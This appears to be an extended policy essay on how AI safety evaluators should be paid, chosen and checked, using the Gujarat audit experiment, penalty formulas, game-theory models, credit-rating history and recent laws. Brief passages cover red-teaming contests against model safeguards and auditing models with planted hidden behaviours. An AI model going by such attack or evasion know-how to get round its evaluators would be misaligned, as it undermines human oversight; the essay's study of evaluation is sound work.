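The factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been chance. The estimate is also affected by a few very dirty factories in the control group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

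The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the factories that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters. Better reports changed what factories did because the regulator was ready to act on them, and the worst polluters had the most to fear. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases when a factory was only slightly over.

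### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment, higher fees or repeat checks each contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could accept a higher fee without doing more work if nobody checked their readings, and checks alone would be weak if factories could still hire auditors known to be lenient.

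The accuracy bonus began a year later, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. When it began, reported pollution in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group and the earlier trend, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the bonus started for every auditor in the new system at once, so another change at the same time could have contributed.

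The bonus was probably not enough by itself. The researchers estimate that travelling to a factory and taking the measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees. An auditor who skipped the visit and dropped from the top pay band to the bottom would have lost only 17,500. Auditors had also reported more pollution under the new system in the first year, before the bonus was introduced. They may have worried that the regulator would stop assigning them factories or take away their certification.

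### How AI evaluation differs

Disagreement between two AI evaluators is weaker evidence of bias than a gap between two smoke readings taken from the same chimney with the same equipment, because competent evaluators can honestly disagree about how dangerous a model is. Repeat checks would work best on the parts of an evaluation that others can reproduce, such as test runs and the grading of saved transcripts, and worst on overall judgements of risk, which matter most to the public.

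Random assignment is also harder for AI evaluation. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, and any of them could measure the same pollutants. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations evaluate AI worldwide. Many of these specialise, for example in biology or deception, so only two or three might be able to do a particular job. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. An embedded evaluator needs that time, but the longer it stays, the closer it may become to the developer's staff.

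The most important difference is that Gujarat's factories had to accept an audit, while most AI developers can choose whether to cooperate with an evaluator. A developer could refuse to take part if it was assigned an evaluator it didn't want. Random assignment therefore requires either a law or a commitment that developers would be embarrassed to break.

The size of the effect probably won't carry over either. Many of Gujarat's auditors appear to have made up their readings, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do anything similar, so a reform of AI evaluation may have less false reporting to remove. The experiment does establish that professional auditors, working under rules meant to keep them honest, responded strongly to who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work.

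### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose an evaluator gains g by wrongly clearing a system, a payer repeats a share p of evaluations, and an evaluator caught in a false clearance pays a penalty F. Honesty is the better choice financially if

p × F ≥ g

If g is $100,000, as in the contract renewal example, and the payer repeats 10% of evaluations, the penalty must be at least $1 million. Repeating half of them would lower the minimum penalty to $200,000.

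This assumes that a repeat check always gives the right answer. Suppose it catches a false clearance only half the time (d = 50%) and wrongly condemns an honest evaluation 5% of the time (e = 5%). What matters then is how much more likely a dishonest evaluator is to be punished than an honest one:

p × (d − e) × F ≥ g

With the same g and a 10% chance of a repeat check, the penalty rises to about $2.2 million. An honest evaluator would also expect to lose about $11,000 per evaluation through mistaken penalties, so fees would have to rise to keep good evaluators in the field.

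Many evaluators could not pay a $2.2 million fine. METR, one of the best known, received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to its tax filing (CNBC, 2026). The penalty could instead be the loss of future work, but that deters an evaluator only if the work is valuable enough to it. An evaluator whose fees barely cover its costs has little to lose. Frequent checks are therefore better than enormous fines, although somebody has to pay for them.

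Planted faults could make the checks more reliable, because the organiser knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a funder could give evaluators a model with a known fault in some of their ordinary assignments. If evaluators couldn't tell which assignments these were, they would have a reason to be careful with all of them. An announced trial shows only how well they work when they know they are being watched. But the developer would have to help with the deception, and it might tip off an evaluator it liked.

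Penalties do less about unconscious bias, since an evaluator won't try to avoid a mistake it doesn't know it is making. Repeat checks can still reveal the bias, because an unbiased evaluator's errors should favour the developer only about half the time. If ten results differ from the repeat checks, the chance that nine or more of the differences favour the developer is only about 1% for an unbiased evaluator. In Gujarat's old system, the auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations too low.

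### Developers pay and evaluators disclose

The simplest arrangement is for developers to pay. They have the money, create the risk, and can sign a contract immediately. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would embed evaluators from Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. It said it would fund the work directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

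Accenture has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found that the two companies' press releases about the evaluation did not address this deal. A critical report could damage that business relationship, so Accenture has more reason to please Anthropic than the evaluation fee alone. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning about such arrangements. It audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and overlooked signs of fraud. Accenture won't necessarily do the same, but readers of its findings should know about both contracts.

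Evaluators have started to agree on what they should disclose. In December 2025, eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions and lists questions about how an evaluation was done and what conflicts of interest the evaluator had. Several organisations have adopted it voluntarily. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio says that in every assessment it follows principles that expand on AEF-1.

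For example, SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to assess GPT-6 Astra before release. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed the assessment and ultimately received four days. Readers of the results can take these limits into account, and other evaluators can cite them when they negotiate.

But disclosure didn't give SecureBio any more time, and readers can't know what it would have found in another 16 days. Similarly, a reader who learns that an evaluator has a $500,000 contract with a developer has reason to be suspicious but can't tell how far to adjust the conclusion. Disclosure takes little effort and is worth requiring everywhere. It helps most when readers can turn to another evaluator without the same conflict, but many unreleased models have no such evaluator.

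Jefferson Public Radio reports that in September 2026 more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging leading AI companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and who reduce their conflicts of interest as well as disclosing them. They also asked companies to admit several evaluation groups, each with the same access as the company's own safety staff. Admitting several groups could do a lot to protect independence, because an evaluator that softened its findings would risk being contradicted by another group that had seen the same evidence. It would also be harder for a company to avoid criticism by excluding one group. However, the companies would still decide which groups to admit.

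### Donations and free access

METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and it took none from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. It relies on donors. In August 2026 it announced that they had committed around $71 million over the previous six months, CNBC reports. That is more than five times the contributions it received in all of 2024, but the figures aren't directly comparable because donors may pay out a commitment over several years.

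The best argument for this model is that METR's income doesn't depend on whether a developer likes its report. METR can turn down a job with bad terms and still pay its staff. It also has good reason to protect its credibility, since a reputation for leniency would presumably put off donors who want independent scrutiny.

METR does accept benefits other than fees. It has disclosed, according to NPR, that it can use AI companies' products without paying for all the computing power this takes. METR acknowledged that this and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Testing AI agents takes a great deal of computing power, so this help could be worth a lot of money. Access to unreleased models may be worth even more, because METR couldn't buy it elsewhere.

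METR also disclosed that it works from a research centre, Constellation, that hosts some staff from AI companies, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, which it says balances potential bias against the skills a project needs. These disclosures are to its credit, and they show that refusing fees removes only one of the conflicts. Even if donors paid for METR's computing, it would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

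Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic money unpredictable and insufficient for a large system of evaluation. Donors may also have opinions about AI. An evaluator whose supporters worry about catastrophe could be tempted to make its findings sound more alarming, just as one that depends on developers could be tempted to play them down. Repeat checks would be useful for both kinds of evaluator.

Some evaluators raise money from investors instead. Vals AI, which builds benchmarks for particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026 and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. Investors expect a return, so the company's independence will depend on who its customers are. Businesses that pay to learn which AI system works best want accurate results, but if developers pay, Vals AI will have a conflict of interest because it will depend on money from the companies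 it evaluates.

### A common fund

Pooled funding comes closest to what Duflo and colleagues tested. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading AI company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Since $50 million is more than three times the contributions METR received for 2024, a few large companies could finance a much bigger field of evaluators.

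The fund would choose the assessors as well as pay them. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set requirements for assessors, rotate them so that none stayed with one company too long, and give them a protected way to report interference. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, also wants companies and governments to pool the money. She worries that AI auditing could repeat the mistakes of bond rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for a favourable rating.

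A developer could still put pressure on the fund. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes an assessment can threaten to leave, and the fund's managers may then avoid assigning it the strictest assessors. Companies might also withhold money in the hope that their competitors will pay. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the first money, which is a practical way to begin but gives the companies early influence over the rules. A compulsory levy would stop companies from leaving. The fund would also need an independent board, because companies could otherwise influence the fund through its board.

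Whoever manages the central payments would also have to check the assessors' work. An assessor with guaranteed pay and no client to please may have no reason to flatter a developer, but it also has little reason to work hard. Gujarat's reform combined central payment with repeat checks, and no one has shown that central payment works without them. Gujarat had also tried rotation and certification under its old system, with poor results, so there is little reason to expect those parts of the proposal to work on their own.

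Despite these problems, a pooled fund that chooses the evaluators and checks their work has stronger evidence behind it than the other arrangements, though that evidence comes from factories. Brundage and colleagues think alternatives to payment by the audited company deserve urgent attention, but they decline to recommend one because there is so little evidence about any of them. To gather more, a fund could randomly assign evaluators to some assessments, let developers choose them for others, and have a third group repeat a sample of both.

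### Government and insurers

Governments can avoid relying on fees and donations by employing evaluators themselves. Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in public money. They put METR at between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. UK AISI's evaluators don't need a developer's business to keep their jobs. A government can also pay for work that no customer would buy, such as building shared tests or training new evaluators.

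But governments have interests of their own. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country, or wants to use their models in its armed forces, may not welcome an embarrassing report. It can also cut an institute's budget. UK AISI publishes more than most, but public reports on government assessments are still uncommon, so outsiders often can't tell whether politics affected the findings. And an institute without legal powers depends on developers for access, just as a nonprofit does.

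If AI companies had liability insurance, their insurers would choose the evaluators and would lose money if the evaluators misjudged the risk. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for making this insurance compulsory. It objects that under many current proposals, governments would license private bodies to check AI companies, but the companies would typically still select and pay the body that checked them.

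Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion, and the true chance of a claim for the full amount is 1% a year. The insurer should charge at least $10 million a year. If a lenient evaluator convinces it that the chance is 0.1%, it may charge only $1 million and lose an average of $9 million a year, so it would be willing to pay for a stricter evaluator. The developer could still look for the insurer with the most lenient assessment, but that insurer would lose money if it underestimated the risk.

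This works well for ordinary accidents but less well for the largest risks, because the insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. If an accident causes $50 billion of damage, an insurer with a $1 billion limit pays 2%, and has no more financial reason to prevent that accident than to prevent a $1 billion accident. It also has no reason to look for harms that nobody could successfully sue over. Koivula and Tlaie, who favour insurance in principle, point out that AI risks may be systemic and global, unlike the more local risks car insurers cover. One faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

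Insurers may not want the role. Brundage and colleagues cite insurers' requests to governments about excluding AI-related risks from their policies. A law could require developers to buy cover, but if insurers refused to sell it at a price developers could afford, the government would have to provide it or drop the requirement. Insurers also have few past claims on which to base a price, so they would depend heavily on evaluators at first and would learn which were reliable only as claims came in.

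## Whether competition between evaluators improves their work

Competition makes evaluators better at whatever wins them business, which may not be finding faults. Suppose one evaluator finds nine of the ten serious faults in a typical system and another finds five, for the same price. A developer that wants to fix faults before attackers exploit them will hire the more thorough evaluator, but one that needs a clean report to show customers or a regulator will prefer the other. If most of the demand is for clean reports, the thorough evaluator has to relax its standards or lose business.

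Before a release, security staff may want the harshest test they can get, while sales staff at the same company want something reassuring to publish.

Adding evaluators strengthens whichever kind of competition already prevails. With ten evaluators to choose from instead of two, a developer who wants leniency can usually find a more lenient one, and a buyer who wants strictness can usually find a stricter one.

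### Regulatory markets

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed a system in which AI companies could choose who regulates them but not how safe they have to be. Both authors had ties to OpenAI at the time, and Clark now works at Anthropic, so they know the industry well but also have a stake in how governments regulate it. Their system would work as follows:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, but does not prescribe how to achieve them.
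2. Private organisations develop methods of achieving these outcomes and apply for licences. The government tests their methods before it approves them.
3. The law requires every company in the industry to buy the services of a licensed private regulator. A company can choose its regulator and switch to another.
4. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients, monitors them and can fine them.
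5. The government keeps measuring the outcomes. It can restrict, suspend or withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

Evaluating systems would be a large part of these private regulators' work, though not all of it. The licence is meant to stop them from competing to please clients. Clark and Hadfield expect private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they achieve public goals, because each must meet the government's standard to stay in business.

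Supporters of a market for regulatory services expect it to produce better methods mainly because it would attract money and engineers. In 2017, Google's parent company Alphabet spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation's entire budget was about $6 billion. If companies had to buy regulatory services, investors would have a reason to fund new testing tools, and safety researchers could leave AI companies to build them. A regulator that found a cheaper way to achieve the required outcome could charge less and win clients. The government would also find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies.

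*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) applies the idea to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards. The government would set a date by which developers of the most capable models must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would license a company if its work "warrants high confidence" that attackers could not use a model to help produce certain biological toxins. The group would decide what counts as high confidence and raise its requirements as it learned more from checking the licensed companies.

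Private regulators could also work in several countries. If one regulator audited training data and another tested the finished system, each government could license the regulator whose method it trusted, without first negotiating a common standard. Governments could then compare the methods if they published how well each one worked.

### What the government would have to measure

This system depends on the government noticing when a private regulator is too lenient. For self-driving cars, the government could count accidents. Suppose a good regulator's clients have about 100 accidents a year and a lenient regulator's have 140. Chance would usually change the count of 100 by only about ten, so the government would probably notice the difference within a year.

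A government can't reliably compare regulators by counting disasters when disasters are rare. Suppose a regulator oversees five developers, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year. The chance that none of them causes one in five years is 78%. If a more lenient regulator lets each developer's risk rise to 3%, the chance is still 47%. The government would often see no disasters under either regulator and have no reason to withdraw either regulator's licence.

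The government would therefore have to judge the regulators' methods, as the expert group does in the red-teaming example. Planted-fault trials could help, but if the licence requires evaluators to find eight of ten faults, a developer that only wants approval has no reason to pay extra for an evaluator that finds all ten. Evaluators would compete to pass the trial as cheaply as possible. To keep quality rising, the government would have to raise the pass mark as the best evaluators improved.

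Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that a market can't work if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. Each private regulator would then depend on one or two clients and could hardly afford to lose one. They suggest limiting each regulator's market share and making it easy for companies to switch. But easy switching also helps a company leave a regulator it finds too strict. Governments could allow switching only on fixed dates and require the old regulator to pass its findings on to the new one.

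Clark and Hadfield also hope that private regulators will expose rivals who cheat. The regulators would have a motive to do so, but they would need access to systems that belong to their rivals' clients. Such exposure is more plausible for products that anyone can test than for unreleased models.

### A model of auditors and AI companies

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how a government should pay private regulators. The journal version (Bova, 2024) calls them auditors.

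The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor first chooses between high-quality methods, which catch 60% of unsafe companies in the main example, and cheap methods, which catch none. The companies see this choice before deciding whether to develop their systems safely. They race in pairs for a prize B, which represents the long-term value of the market.

Safe development takes time W and adds a cost of 1 per unit of time. Unsafe development is s times as fast, but may cause a disaster that leaves the company with nothing. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one.

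In the main example, B/W is 100, s is 1.5 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If both companies are safe, each has half a chance of the prize and pays the cost of safety, for an average payoff of 50 − 1, or 49. If one is unsafe and nobody catches it, it has a 40% chance of avoiding disaster and wins 1.5 times as fast, for a payoff of 0.4 × 1.5 × 100, or 60. The same reasoning gives the other payoffs:

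| Company's choice | No effective auditor, rival safe | No effective auditor, rival unsafe | 60% detection, rival safe | 60% detection, rival unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe | 49 | −1 | 49 | 39 |
| Unsafe | 60 | 30 | 44 | 25 |

Without an effective auditor, a company does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Both companies are therefore unsafe and each gets a payoff of 30, although each would get 49 if both were safe. If the auditor has a 60% chance of detecting unsafe behavior, a company does better by being safe, whatever its rival does.

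By the same calculation, auditors need to catch about 43% of unsafe companies before safety is a company's best choice regardless of what its rival does. AuditBench's AI agent found planted behaviours at a higher rate than that in the easiest type of model, but at only about half that rate in the hardest. This suggests that evaluators can't assume they will catch 43% of unsafe companies, although finding a planted behaviour isn't the same as catching an unsafe company.

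More generally, if the prize is large and nobody detects unsafe conduct, companies choose safety only when the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/(3s). As a group, they would be better off choosing it whenever the risk is above 1 − 1/s. With s at 1.5, these thresholds are 78% and 33%. Bova and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, and it is where auditors can do most good. (Their printed conditions have the inequality signs reversed, and one printed payoff lacks the factor s. The versions given here fit their own example.)

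### Bounties and vigilant incentives

In a model by Bova and colleagues, high-quality auditing costs 1 more than low-quality auditing, and the government can't see which kind it is paying for. The paper compares two ways of paying auditors 1.2 per company. Under a bounty, an auditor gets the money only for catching an unsafe company. Under a vigilant incentive, every auditor gets the money but has to return it if the government discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company.

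The table shows what auditors earn if companies behave safely only when they face a high-quality auditor. It also includes a flat payment that auditors always keep.

| Payment rule | High-quality auditor | Low-quality auditor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flat payment | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because a good auditor deters unsafe conduct and then has nobody to catch. A larger bounty wouldn't help, since the auditor would still never collect it. The vigilant incentive works because it pays for deterrence. The high-quality auditor keeps its payment, while the low-quality auditor loses it when its clients turn out to be unsafe.

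For the vigilant incentive to make high quality the better choice, the payment g must satisfy

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

where r_l and r_h are the profits of low- and high-quality auditors before the payment, and p_l is the share of unsafe companies that a low-quality auditor catches. The square reflects the fact that an auditor has to catch both companies in a race to keep its money. If low-quality auditors catch nobody, g only has to exceed the extra cost of 1. If they catch half, it has to exceed 1.33.

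Bova and colleagues then simulated auditors and companies that copy more successful peers and only rarely try something new. With bounties, no auditor invested in high-quality methods in the long run, and companies in the dilemma zone stayed unsafe. With vigilant incentives, many but not all auditors invested. Once companies routinely behave safely, a low-quality auditor can keep its payment too, so some auditors cut their costs and unsafe conduct returns. They also report that combining the two payment rules worked less well than the vigilant incentive alone.

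Generous payments can lead to what the researchers call overregulation, where auditors slow companies down even though the risk is low. Their example is language models with a 50% risk of disaster and a fourfold speed advantage from skipping safety work. At that speed advantage, safety work is worthwhile in their model only when the risk is above 75%, so auditing would mostly do harm.

That conclusion is hard to accept, because the basic model counts only the companies' payoffs and ignores harm to everyone else. Adding harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefit of getting the technology early made auditing much more valuable. The version with outside harm is the relevant one for AI systems that could injure people who never chose to use them.

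### The assumptions behind the result

Companies in the model can see how hard an auditor works before they decide how to behave. This assumption is fairly realistic, since a developer knows who is testing its AI system, for how long and with what access. If companies couldn't see the auditor's effort, some would take a chance and get caught, and bounties would work better than they do in the model.

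The vigilant incentive also requires the government to discover what auditors miss. Suppose it discovers only a share m of the cases in which a low-quality auditor misses unsafe conduct. High-quality auditing then pays only if m times the payment g exceeds the extra cost of 1. If the government discovers a quarter of the misses, the payment must be more than four times the extra cost. The share could easily be that low with AI, since even the victims of a break-in may not notice it, as Anthropic found when it reviewed its own tests.

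Reducing the number of AI companies to about ten weakened the benefit of the incentives, while reducing the number of auditors to about ten made no difference to the results. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, so the incentives may help less where the risks are greatest.

The model's most important omission is that companies don't choose their auditors. It matches them instead, and Bova says that it leaves out what determines competition between auditors. It also leaves out collusion, although Bova and colleagues warn that a company's rewards to a friendly regulator might outweigh anything the government pays. The model is therefore useful for designing payments, but it isn't evidence that regulatory markets would work if developers chose their own evaluators. Its results apply at least as well to pooled funding, because a common fund can assign evaluators and take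 back their fees.

The researchers also compare private auditors with a government that regulates companies directly. Unlike the auditors, the government prevents all unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone, but it causes much more overregulation outside it. This is because the researchers assume that a government regulator always makes the maximum effort, while private auditors stop investing when they can't deter anyone. A public regulator that could scale back its inspections would not have this disadvantage.

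A bounty could still work if the government paid auditors for catching faults that it had planted itself, because there would always be something to find, however well the companies behaved. In the model's terms, an auditor that finds 60% of planted faults and examines one per contract would recover the extra cost of 1 if the bounty were above 1.67. The auditor would then have a reason to stay alert even after deterring its clients.

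### Credit ratings, aircraft and medical devices

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. According to Clark and Hadfield, investors originally paid for these ratings, which gave agencies a reason to be accurate. US regulators began using the ratings in the 1930s, for example by barring banks from buying bonds the agencies considered speculative. In the 1970s, the agencies began charging borrowers instead. Borrowers needed good ratings to sell bonds to regulated institutions, whether or not the ratings were accurate.

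Credit rating agencies gave Enron high ratings almost until it went bankrupt in 2001. In the 2008 financial crisis, whole classes of securities fell very quickly from AAA, the highest rating, to junk status.

Government supervision was weak throughout. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, began approving rating agencies in 1973 but did not supervise them directly. A 2006 law gave it more power but barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. After the crisis, Congress created an office to review every agency each year. The office's public reports do not name the agencies that break the rules, and it cannot take enforcement action itself.

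Clark and Hadfield cite a study by Baghai and Becker (2019) that shows more directly how rating agencies compete. Errors had forced S&P to withdraw some ratings, which hurt its reputation. It recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors, which suggests that its clients did not mainly want accuracy.

Clark and Hadfield blame the failures on weak supervision and a lack of competition, since Moody's and S&P dominate the market even though the government has approved ten agencies. These explanations are compatible only if supervision comes first, because as long as borrowers pay for ratings and nobody checks them, an additional agency gives borrowers another chance to find a lenient one. We can't tell from this history how much each factor contributed, because the industry had paying borrowers, weak supervision and two dominant agencies at the same time.

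So many financial rules relied on credit ratings that a threat to withdraw a rating agency's approval was hardly credible. AI regulators could face the same difficulty. If one evaluator certified most of the leading developers, withdrawing its licence would leave them all without a certificate at once. Governments could make the threat more credible by ensuring that other licensed evaluators had enough spare capacity to take over.

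Aircraft certification in the United States shows that supervision can become very weak. The Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers do much of the certification work. Until a change in the mid-2000s, the manufacturers paid the people who did this work, but those people reported to the agency. After the change, the manufacturers managed them too. Clark and Hadfield see this as a cause of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

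A government review in 2015 found that one inspector responsible for nearly 400 such people had checked the work of nine in a year. At that rate, checking everyone once would take about 44 years. The Boeing case shows that a government can delegate safety work and then fail to fund the supervision that a regulatory market would need. It isn't evidence about competition, because Boeing did not compete with other certifiers.

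The Medical Device Single Audit Program is closer to what Clark and Hadfield propose. A manufacturer hires an approved private auditor, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept the auditor's report. The programme also sends people to watch auditors at work. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, when 14 auditing organisations had full or probationary recognition.

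This growth shows that manufacturers prefer one audit to several and that many private auditors are willing to work under supervision. It doesn't show whether the audits find more unsafe devices, and Clark and Hadfield thought in 2020 that it was too early to tell. Regulators in the programme may prescribe detailed standards, which leaves auditors less room to invent better methods than they would have in a regulatory market.

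### Bounties for faults in a test

Evaluators can also compete for bounties, where anyone who finds a fault can claim the money and no client has to choose between evaluators. Software companies have long paid bounties for security flaws, and OpenAI launched such a programme in 2023. Bova cites evidence that these programmes consistently find flaws for about the cost of hiring a few more software engineers.

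These programmes avoid the problem that bounties have in the model because the company offers the money itself, wants to know about the flaws and isn't usually punished for having them. If a regulator began to penalise companies based on bounty reports, the companies would have a reason to make flaws harder to find. Bova also warns that bounties are a poor substitute for a full audit because they may miss problems in a system's basic design.

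Bounties work well for finding faults in benchmarks, because a wrong answer key is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. At $500 per confirmed fault, bounties for the 147 FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI corrected or removed would have cost $73,500, plus the cost of checking the reports.

A bounty for finding faulty questions becomes a weaker incentive as the test improves. Suppose a reviewer needs two hours to check a question and finds every fault. When 42% of the questions are faulty, as in FrontierMath before its repair, a $500 bounty pays an average of $105 an hour. When only 4% are faulty, it pays $10 an hour, and competent reviewers will stop looking. The benchmark's owner can raise the bounty, or plant some faults and pay the same bounty for finding them.

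Planted faults would also show reviewers when to stop looking. If they find 15 of 20 planted faults and 60 real ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, they have probably found about three-quarters of the real faults, so about 20 remain.

Bounties can also attract bad reports. Bova and colleagues worry that auditors who earn money by catching unsafe conduct will invent or exaggerate it. One remedy is to charge for reports that fail the check. If a confirmed report earns R and a rejected one costs L, it pays to submit a report only when the chance of being right is above

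L / (R + L)

With a bounty of $500 for a real fault and a charge of $50 for a mistaken report, people will report anything they think has more than a 9% chance of being a real fault. A charge of $500 raises this threshold to 50%, which saves the owner time but discourages people from reporting faults they are unsure about. The lower charge is probably better for a benchmark, where checking a report takes little work compared with finding the fault.

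A public bounty can't cover secret questions unless the owner reveals them. The owner can publish just a random sample and stop using those questions in the test. If reviewers find faults in five of 50 published questions, about 10% of the remaining secret questions are probably faulty. The owner could then judge whether a confidential expert review was worth paying for.

### Prizes and open contests

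A prize can pay for a new test without committing the sponsor to one evaluator in advance. The main difficulty is deciding which entry is best. Judges could check how well each test predicts an outcome that people care about, whereas *EvalResearchBench* rewarded agreement with established benchmarks. For a programming test, the outcome might be whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's work.

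How a sponsor divides the money affects who enters. If ten equally good teams compete for a single $500,000 prize, each would win $50,000 on average. A small team won't enter if a good test costs $80,000 to build. For the same total, the sponsor could pay five teams $40,000 each for a trial version and award $300,000 to the best finished test. Each of the five would receive $100,000 on average.

Open red-teaming contests invite many people to attack a model's safeguards and reward the attacks that work. They are particularly useful for finding rare failures, because a crowd makes far more attempts than a small team could. Contestants also have different languages and habits, so they may try things that a professional team would not.

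The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of safety because it depends on how many people took part and how much they could win. A model with 50 successful attacks against it may be safer than one with 20 if ten times as many people attacked it. To compare two models, organisers should have the same participants attack both at the same time, without telling them which is which.

Evaluators need to triage and reproduce successful attacks, as they do incidents, before turning them into a lasting test. An attack that works only a fifth of the time may have entered the collection because it happened to succeed during the contest. Running it once on a new model will usually make that model look safe, even if it is just as vulnerable as the old one. Evaluators should therefore run every attack many times on both models.

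### Several evaluators examining one system

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* argues that when several evaluators audit the same system, they are more likely to catch risks before harm occurs. It also warns that audits can create false confidence and that developers may overfit to them. Overfitting should be harder when evaluators use different methods, because a developer would have to satisfy all of them.

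The way evaluators are paid can encourage them to work differently from one another. Suppose a fund assigns three evaluators to a model and pays $12,000 for each confirmed fault, divided equally among those who found it. An evaluator earns $4,000 for a fault that all three find and $12,000 for one that nobody else finds. This gives each evaluator a reason to look where its rivals aren't looking and to develop methods they don't have. It addresses the danger that a shared blind spot will make all three miss the same fault.

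The fund would still need to pay a basic fee, because a careful evaluator may find nothing wrong with a sound system. It could also plant a few faults, so that careful work earned more than the fee even when the system was otherwise sound. Three evaluations cost about three times as much as one, so the fund might use this arrangement only for the most capable models and a random sample of the others.

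Rewarding unique findings also gives evaluators a reason to keep their best methods secret, which would slow the whole field's progress. The fund could require evaluators to disclose their methods to one another after each round, once it had paid for the findings. An evaluator would then benefit from a new method for one round before its rivals could use it.

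## How regulators use evaluations and keep requirements current

A law can name a particular test or require developers to use the best methods available. A named test is easy to enforce because a regulator can check whether the developer ran it and what the model scored, but tests become outdated. If a legislature had written SWE-bench Verified into law in 2024, it would have needed a replacement by early 2026, when OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. If the legislature had then adopted SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as the successor, it would have needed to amend the law again within five months.

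A duty to use the best methods stays current without amendments but is harder to enforce. The choice of harness can greatly change a result, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. If a developer used the standard harness to assess a dangerous capability, a regulator could object that a better method was available. The developer could reply that the standard harness allows a fair comparison with other models. A court would then have to settle a technical question that evaluators disagree about.

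Lawmakers can avoid naming a test by setting a required outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, but someone still has to measure that outcome, which is difficult when disasters are rare. Lawmakers can also refer to a technical standard that an agency can revise without a new law, though this gives much of the legislature's power to whoever writes the standard. An expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider a rule, but a useful rule may lapse if they can't agree to renew it. A review clause avoids that danger, but the review may change nothing or come too late. For example, a yearly review could have missed the whole period in which OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro.

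### Rules in the European Union, Illinois and California

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives these developers a voluntary way to show they meet them. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers, through the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

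California enacted two laws in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations, which are private bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors (successive drafts in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
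|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Binding; audits start in 2028 | Voluntary for developers | Binding on auditors from 2029 |
| Who may evaluate | Independent experts with relevant technical skills | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Auditors that the state designates | Registered auditors |
| Who checks the evaluator | No dedicated inspector | No dedicated inspector in the audit rules | A state agency, which can suspend or end a designation | The same agency, or the accountancy board for accountants |
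| What the government receives | The developer's unredacted safety framework | Redacted audit reports, risk summaries and incident reports | Yearly reports on evaluators' methods and funding | Registration details and misconduct reports |
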